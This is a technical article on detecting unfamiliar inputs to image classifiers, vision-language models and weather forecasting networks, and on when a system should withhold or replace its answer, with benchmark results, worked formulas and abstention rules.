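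Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues improved MCM in *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) by averaging the scores from several layers of CLIP. They chose the combination of layers whose scores on familiar images were the most concentrated, which requires no unfamiliar images. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known names, the average FPR95 over four sets of unfamiliar images fell from 42.3% to 30.7% for one version of CLIP and from 45.6% to 29.0% for another.

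Although the first version improved on average, its FPR95 rose from 37% to 46% on one set of scene photographs. On textures, it fell from 57% to 26%. Combining layers helped newer image-text models such as SigLIP 2 less reliably, which Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute to less useful predictions in those models' earlier layers.

### Checks on the input

Ordinary software can catch some missing inputs before a model runs. For a question about a picture, it can count the attached images, open each file, and measure how much the pixels vary. A failed upload gives a count of zero, and a black image gives a variation of zero. The software must check the image data rather than rely on text saying that an image is attached, because such text was enough to produce many of the mirages that Asadi and colleagues recorded.

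An X-ray of the wrong patient passes all these tests. Medical image files usually contain a patient identifier, which software can compare with the one in the request. This check uses information that is not in the picture, so it can catch an error that a detector for unfamiliar inputs misses.

For a weather model, software can compare each value with its physical limits, such as 0% to 100% for relative humidity. Such limits would catch some of the random starting states that Lizerbram and colleagues gave FourCastNetv2, which included negative humidity, but random pressures scaled to match real data would mostly pass. A check on neighbouring values is more useful here. If a variable has variance σ² and its values at neighbouring grid points have a correlation of r, then

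average squared difference between neighbours = 2σ²(1 − r)

For independent random numbers, r is 0 and the result is 2σ². For a smooth pressure map with r = 0.99, it is 0.02σ², one hundredth as large. The check has to be done before the first forecast step, because FourCastNetv2's pressure map was already smooth after 84 hours.

Comparing neighbouring values doesn't catch every fault. Adding 20 hPa to the pressure everywhere leaves the differences between neighbours unchanged, but it raises the global average by 20 hPa. Software can detect that rise because the average normally hardly changes from day to day, since the mass of the atmosphere is nearly constant. A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives plausible values, so software has to check whether its readings still change over time.

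Developers can also compare a model's answers with and without the input. If p(a | q, v) is the probability of answer a to question q with image v, and p(a | q) is the probability without it, one measure of the difference is

D = Σₐ p(a | q, v) log [p(a | q, v) / p(a | q)]

If a model choosing between "melanoma" and "harmless" gives "melanoma" a probability of 68% without the picture and 95% with it, D is 0.22. If the probability stays at 68% with the picture, D is zero and the answer depends only on the question. For models that return only text, developers can ask the question several times with the picture and several times without it, then compare how often each answer appears.

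Comparing a model's answers with and without the images is most informative over many cases. If the answers hardly ever change when the images are removed, the model is not using them. In a single case, the answer may barely change even if the model used the image, since a real scan may confirm the most likely diagnosis. A large change does not prove that the answer is justified, because the wrong patient's X-ray can also change the answer.

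The same comparison works for forecasts. A forecaster can run a weather model several times from today's atmosphere, and then from the atmosphere on the same date in other years. At first, the forecasts for a town depend on the starting state. Once the runs from today's atmosphere differ from one another as much as they differ from the other runs, the starting state no longer helps to predict that town's weather. Any rain in a single run after that point reflects the season rather than evidence about that day.

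### Detectors for forecasting models

Researchers developed and tested the detectors above on images, and some need changes before they can work on forecasts. Scores based on logits can work on a model like MetNet, which divides rainfall into bins, but not on FourCastNetv2 or AIFS Single, which output amounts and have no logits. The feature methods are easier to transfer because every neural network has internal activations that developers can compare with those from training.

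Measuring how much of an input's variation lies outside the main patterns in past data would clearly detect a random atmosphere. Suppose developers find the 500 patterns that account for most of the variation in past pressure maps on a grid of about a million points. If a map consisted of independent random numbers, standardised to have equal variance, those patterns would account for an average of only 500 / 1,000,000, or 0.05%, of its variation. Almost all of its variation would therefore lie outside the patterns, compared with a much smaller share for a real map.

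An unprecedented storm is hard to detect with a single score for the whole globe, because a tropical cyclone 1,000 km across covers about 0.15% of the Earth's surface and would hardly change the score. Developers could compute a separate score for each region, but with hundreds of regions, a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs in each would give false alarms every day.

An unfamiliar outcome can also develop from a familiar starting state. In the cyclone experiment of Sun and colleagues, many forecasts began before the storm exceeded the range of the training data, so a detector applied to the starting state might have had little to flag. The networks then forecast too weak a storm, and their output also stayed within the familiar range. A detector that examined only the inputs and outputs could accept every step of such a forecast, even though the real storm went far beyond anything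 in the training data.

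## How well detection works, and when a system should withhold its answer

Researchers test a detector by giving it familiar images and images from another dataset, then measuring how well its scores separate the two. The result depends heavily on which dataset they choose. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, divides the unfamiliar datasets into near sets, which show things that resemble the training classes, and far sets, which don't. It then averages the AUROC within each group. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, Lee and Kang list SSB-hard and NINCO as near sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far sets. For CIFAR-100, the similar photographs of CIFAR-10 are a near set and handwritten digits are a far one.

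Small differences between published results mean little. Lee and Kang found that weighting the two groups of datasets equally, rather than weighting each dataset equally, changed the same detectors' CIFAR-100 results by more than one percentage point.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar sets

Many older test sets contained objects that the classifier had learned. A collection of textures, for example, may include honeycombs, which are also an ImageNet class. In 2023, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected samples of the popular test sets by hand, found ImageNet objects in them, and then built NINCO from images they had checked individually.

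When a test set of supposedly unfamiliar images includes familiar objects, a detector that correctly accepts those objects is marked wrong. Suppose 20% of the images in the set show familiar objects. If the detector accepts 95% of those and 12% of the unfamiliar ones, its measured FPR95 is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 12%, or 28.6%, more than twice the true rate of 12%.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report results for both kinds of set in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They tested 21 detectors on each set, using EVA02-L, a vision transformer that labels 91.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The table shows the best result for some of the sets.

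| Test set | Images | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Cleaned samples from 11 older sets | 2,715 | 12.2% | 97.4% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

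The best FPR95 averages 23% across the 11 complete older sets but is 12% on the cleaned samples. Familiar objects therefore probably caused many of the apparent errors, although the samples may not represent the 11 sets equally. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best detector after seeing the results.

The last row comes from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled its 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators re-examine these with the help of a language model and reverse image search. The annotators confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 contained an ImageNet object. The annotators could not settle the remaining 980, so even people with time and tools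 often can't tell whether an image belongs to one of the classes.

These 655 images are close to a worst case for photographs. More than half show a near relative of the class on the original label. They also come from the same population and collection process as the familiar images, so a detector can't use differences in camera, framing or style. The training images probably contain the same kinds of labelling mistake. The 65% therefore measures how well a detector recognises that no label fits when the picture doesn't look as if it came from elsewhere.

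Image-text models did better when the researchers gave them names for things outside the known classes. The researchers asked a language model for about 20 near relatives of each ImageNet class, which produced some 19,600 names. The average FPR95 of eight image-text models was 58.6% with these names, compared with 74.6% with dictionary names chosen to be unlike the known classes. With the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test, the average was 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%. The models can recognise most of these objects, but developers rarely know in advance which names they will need.

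### Why no detector wins everywhere

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested whether how a network is trained affects detection. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods, using eight unfamiliar datasets.

The type of unfamiliar dataset accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than the choice of either alone. SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, but it ranked only about fifth on a typical network.

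Several detectors, including SCALE and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop such methods. These detectors rely on the sizes of the network's feature values, which newer training methods change. MixUp, for example, compresses the features by blending pairs of training pictures and their labels. These results support the earlier explanation for ReAct's contradictory results on two ResNet-50 networks. Detectors that use distances or the way features vary together were more stable, so Krumpl and colleagues recommend them for networks trained with newer methods.

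Greater accuracy didn't reliably improve detection either. Among networks less accurate than the original ResNet-50, which labels 76% of images correctly, detection tended to improve with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Among more accurate networks, it didn't: the correlation was −0.08, too weak to show that greater accuracy made detection much worse.

If the best detector depends on the network, developers need a way to choose one without knowing what unfamiliar inputs will arrive. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to predict the best detector from the geometry of a network's features. During training, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their average, and the averages spread out evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. They described each network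 with eight measurements of this pattern, used results from VGG-13, a type of convolutional network, to learn which of 22 detectors suit which measurements, and then predicted a shortlist for another type, ResNet-18.

The best detector on each shortlist came close to the best of all 22. Its shortfall was 55% smaller for near sets and 80% smaller for far sets than the shortfall from always using the strongest single detector. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because each shortlist contained about eight detectors and was scored by its best one, which a developer would not know how to pick. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, which are a fairer standard, the shortfall was 36% to 65% smaller. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. So far, the geometry is therefore a useful guide only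 between closely related networks.

### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that the trouble goes deeper than the choice of detector. If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an input x is one of them:

p(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / [π p(x | OOD) + (1 − π) p(x | ID)]

ID stands for in-distribution. A classifier doesn't estimate any of these terms, because it is trained only to tell the known classes apart. Detectors built on it measure either uncertainty about the label or how unusual the features are, and neither is the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

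Their simplest test used the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. The network labelled 95% of new pictures from its three classes correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Detectors that treat doubt about the label as a sign of an unfamiliar input can also wrongly flag familiar photographs that show several classes at once. When Li and colleagues compared only such ImageNet photographs with the ImageNet-OOD set, logit-based detectors scored an AUROC of about 0.6.

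To find out how much information the features contain, researchers trained a linear classifier directly on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They call it an oracle because no real detector has this advantage. It still couldn't fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the hardest sets. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet images, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. This error shrank only slowly as networks got larger.

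In a related test, the Mahalanobis method used only the feature directions that best separated a given unfamiliar set from familiar inputs. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist. The features therefore contain much of the information needed for detection, but which part matters depends on inputs that developers haven't seen.

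A detector could do better than the oracle. The oracle uses a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate the sets better. It also uses only the last layer, while other detectors can use earlier layers or the image itself.

Li and colleagues also reject the usual remedies:

- Disagreement within an ensemble or a Bayesian network reflects uncertainty about the model, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In their experiment, detection got worse with more training data.
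- Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered pictures of the known classes, which the network should still have labelled correctly.
- An extra "other" class works only for things like its training examples. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes.

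The case against ensembles is the weakest of these, because the experiment varied only the final layer's weights, which enough data will determine completely. A whole deep network has many possible sets of weights that agree on familiar images and differ on others, so the members of an ensemble may still disagree on unfamiliar images however much data they are trained on.

A perfect density model would not solve the problem either, because the formula also needs p(x | OOD). In one of their examples, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar values has an AUROC of only 86%, because it rejects values far below 0, which are almost certainly familiar. A badly wrong density centred far below 0 reaches 92%, because it treats higher values as less familiar.

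### What familiar data can teach

Theorists have asked whether any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar data. They call a task learnable if some method, given enough training examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector in every case under consideration. Continuing work begun in 2022, Fang, Li and Liu found a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and used it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings (*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2024).

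Suppose familiar values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Unfamiliar values are spread evenly between 2 and 3 in one case, and between 0.9 and 1.1 in another. Accepting everything up to 1 makes no mistakes in the first case but lets through half of the unfamiliar values in the second. Accepting only values up to 0.9 is better in the second case, if both kinds of mistake count equally, but in the first it rejects a tenth of familiar values without catching any more unfamiliar ones. Nobody could choose the right rule from familiar data alone, however much they had, because the familiar data are identical in both cases.

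Fang and colleagues add that some of the conditions behind their negative results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. Several negative results then become positive, and the paper gives methods that achieve these positive results. The relaxed definition helps where a detector needs a large sample to find the edge of the familiar region, but not in the example above, where more data never helps.

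### How far the objections reach

Practical results answer part of the criticism. A detector doesn't need to estimate the exact probability that an input is unfamiliar if its score usually rises and falls with that probability. On the cleaned test sets, the best combinations with EVA02-L accepted only 12% to 19% of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues themselves agree that pre-training on many classes generally helps, but not that it removes the underlying mismatch.

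Krumpl and colleagues also show that not every detector measures doubt about the label. They compared three detectors by splitting the familiar images into those the network labelled correctly and those it labelled incorrectly. One of the three, GRAM, compares how features vary together in early and late layers. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of groups.

| Detector | Correctly labelled vs unfamiliar | Wrongly labelled vs unfamiliar | Correctly vs wrongly labelled |
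|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91% | 68% | 85% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89% | 84% | 63% |
| GRAM | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The softmax probability confuses hard familiar images with unfamiliar ones, as Li and colleagues describe. GRAM avoids this problem and separates unfamiliar images equally well from easy and hard familiar ones. However, it still relies on how unusual the features are, so their objection to that approach applies to it.

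The last column suggests another reply, which is that doubt about the label is useful to the many users who care more about whether the answer is right than where the input came from. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier treat unfamiliar inputs as one cause of failure among several. They found that simple scores based on the probabilities were best at spotting ordinary mistakes, which even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss.

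### Detectors that recognise the test set

Some researchers fit detectors to examples of unfamiliar images, then test them on new images from the same datasets. In an October 2026 study, Lee and Kang checked whether such a detector learns to recognise unfamiliar images in general or only those datasets. They repeated the test, each time leaving one unfamiliar dataset out of the fitting and scoring the detector on it.

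| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same datasets | ImageNet, dataset left out | CIFAR-100, same datasets | CIFAR-100, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant, on a separate validation dataset | 89.4% | 89.4% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| A weighting of 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| A weighting of all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

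On ImageNet, about three quarters of the gain from fitting all the features disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the detector that scored best in the usual test was six points worse than one with nothing fitted. The common practice of tuning a single constant on a designated validation dataset did no harm.

Geometry explains the loss. Let L be the distance between the average familiar image and the average image of one unfamiliar dataset, in standard deviations, and let θ be the angle between that direction and the shared direction of the other unfamiliar datasets. A linear detector fitted to the dataset separates it by L, and one fitted to the others separates it by L cos θ, so the loss is

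L (1 − cos θ)

With L = 3, a cosine of 0.42 reduces the separation from 3 to 1.26 and the AUROC from 98% to 81%, while a cosine of 0.91 reduces the AUROC only to 97%. Lee and Kang measured an average cosine of 0.42 when the detector's input included information about which known class an image was near, and 0.91 when that information was hidden. With the first kind of input, a detector may learn, for example, that one dataset's images tend to be near "daisy", which doesn't help with a dataset of textures.

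Training on outliers carries a similar risk. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that outlier images collected from the internet often contain familiar objects, and that a network may learn low-level differences between the familiar and outlier datasets instead of differences in what the pictures show.

### Why most alarms are false

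Even a detector that transfers well can raise mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar inputs are often rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It raises 60 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 11% of its alarms are correct, and it misses 40 unfamiliar inputs.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects this, because neither depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If half of the inputs were unfamiliar, as in many benchmarks, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Even if the detector caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs, it would still raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be right. If it caught 60, it could flag only 60 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 0.6%, for half of its alarms to be right. A stricter limit on false alarms normally means catching fewer unfamiliar inputs.

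With 555 alarms, someone must check about nine inputs to find each unfamiliar one. That much work may be acceptable for medical scans but not for holiday photographs.

Alarms are much more informative when unfamiliar inputs arrive together. This detector raises about five alarms per 100 familiar inputs. If the alarms are independent, only about one in a hundred such batches produces more than ten. If a camera fails and every picture becomes unfamiliar, the detector raises about 60 alarms per 100 pictures. A hospital that installs a new scanner could notice the change from the rate of alarms within a day, even though it can't trust any single alarm.

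### When to withhold an answer

C. K. Chow published a rule in 1970 for deciding when a classifier should abstain. Suppose a wrong answer costs C, withholding the answer costs R, and the answer has a probability p of being right. Answering then costs (1 − p)C on average, so the system should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − R/C

If a wrong answer is as bad as 20 referrals to a doctor, the system should answer when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is as bad as five referrals, 80% is enough.

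The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. A network that assigns "sheep" a 95% probability for every green hillside still meets the 95% threshold on the hikers' photographs, where it is right 20% of the time. The stated confidence must therefore be calibrated for the inputs the system receives, including unfamiliar ones.

That calculation can take into account whether an input raised an alarm. Suppose the classifier in the alarm example gets 98% of familiar inputs right and all unfamiliar ones wrong. Of the flagged inputs, 89% are familiar, so the chance of a right answer is 0.89 × 98%, or 87%. For unflagged inputs, it is 97.6%. With a threshold of 95%, the system should refer every flagged input and answer the rest. With a threshold of 80%, it should answer even the flagged inputs, because most of them are false alarms.

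To compare ways of abstaining, researchers draw a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. They add answers one at a time, from most to least confident, and record the risk at each step. If a system gives ten answers and the seventh and tenth are wrong, the risk is zero up to 60% coverage, 14% at 70% and 20% at full coverage. The average risk over the ten points is 6%, and a lower average is better.

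If the wrong answers are instead the first and the tenth, the average rises to 0.30, because one confident mistake affects every later point. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore also use a generalised version that divides the mistakes by the number of all inputs rather than the number answered. The two averages are then 0.05 and 0.11. Both versions penalise confident mistakes most, which suits a system whose users can't check its answers.

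A detector that is worse at finding unfamiliar inputs can still give a lower risk at the same coverage. Without referrals, the classifier in the alarm example makes 198 mistakes on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones, a risk of 3.0%. Referring the 555 flagged inputs lowers the risk to 2.4% if the detector's false alarms are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs, as GRAM's scores were. If the system instead refers the 555 inputs with the lowest confidence, and these include only 30 unfamiliar inputs but half of the mistakes on familiar ones, the risk falls to 1.8%.

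Abstaining more often is not always safer. A driving system may treat photographs taken at night as unfamiliar even when it can still recognise the cars in them. If it abstained on all of them, it would be useless after dark. Li and colleagues point out that developers usually want a network to handle mild changes in appearance rather than flag them. The vision-language model that learned to decline black and unrelated images also declined 22% of questions that came with the right picture.

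### What to offer instead of an answer

A system that withholds its answer needs something to put in its place, and the best substitute depends on why the evidence is lacking.

A person can help when the input contains the evidence but the model can't use it. For example, a person will recognise the aeroplane even though the cat-and-dog classifier has no label for it. If a scan fails to upload, a person can't diagnose it either, so the system should ask for the image again. Referrals also work only if people have time to check them. If 555 cases reach a doctor and only 60 deserve attention, the doctor may start to approve them without looking closely. The system should state the reason for each referral, such as a missing image, a patient identifier that doesn't match or an unfamiliar kind of picture.

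When the weather goes beyond a learned model's training record, a physics-based forecast is a natural substitute because its equations don't depend on past examples of the event. It doesn't help when the input is faulty, because both models start from an estimate of the same atmosphere, and an error in that estimate affects both. Knowing when to switch is difficult because a learned model can forecast too weak a storm while its input and output both look ordinary. Forecasters can run both models every day and investigate when they disagree widely about a dangerous event, without waiting for a detector.

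If the input contains no information about the outcome, the best answer is the base rate. A weather service can replace a definite forecast of rain three months ahead with "rain falls on 30% of days at this time of year". A medical model that is missing its image could give the usual frequencies of the possible diagnoses, provided it states that it has no image and that the frequencies come from patients like this one. If an object belongs to none of the known classes, the base rates of those classes are all wrong, and the model should report that none of the labels fits.
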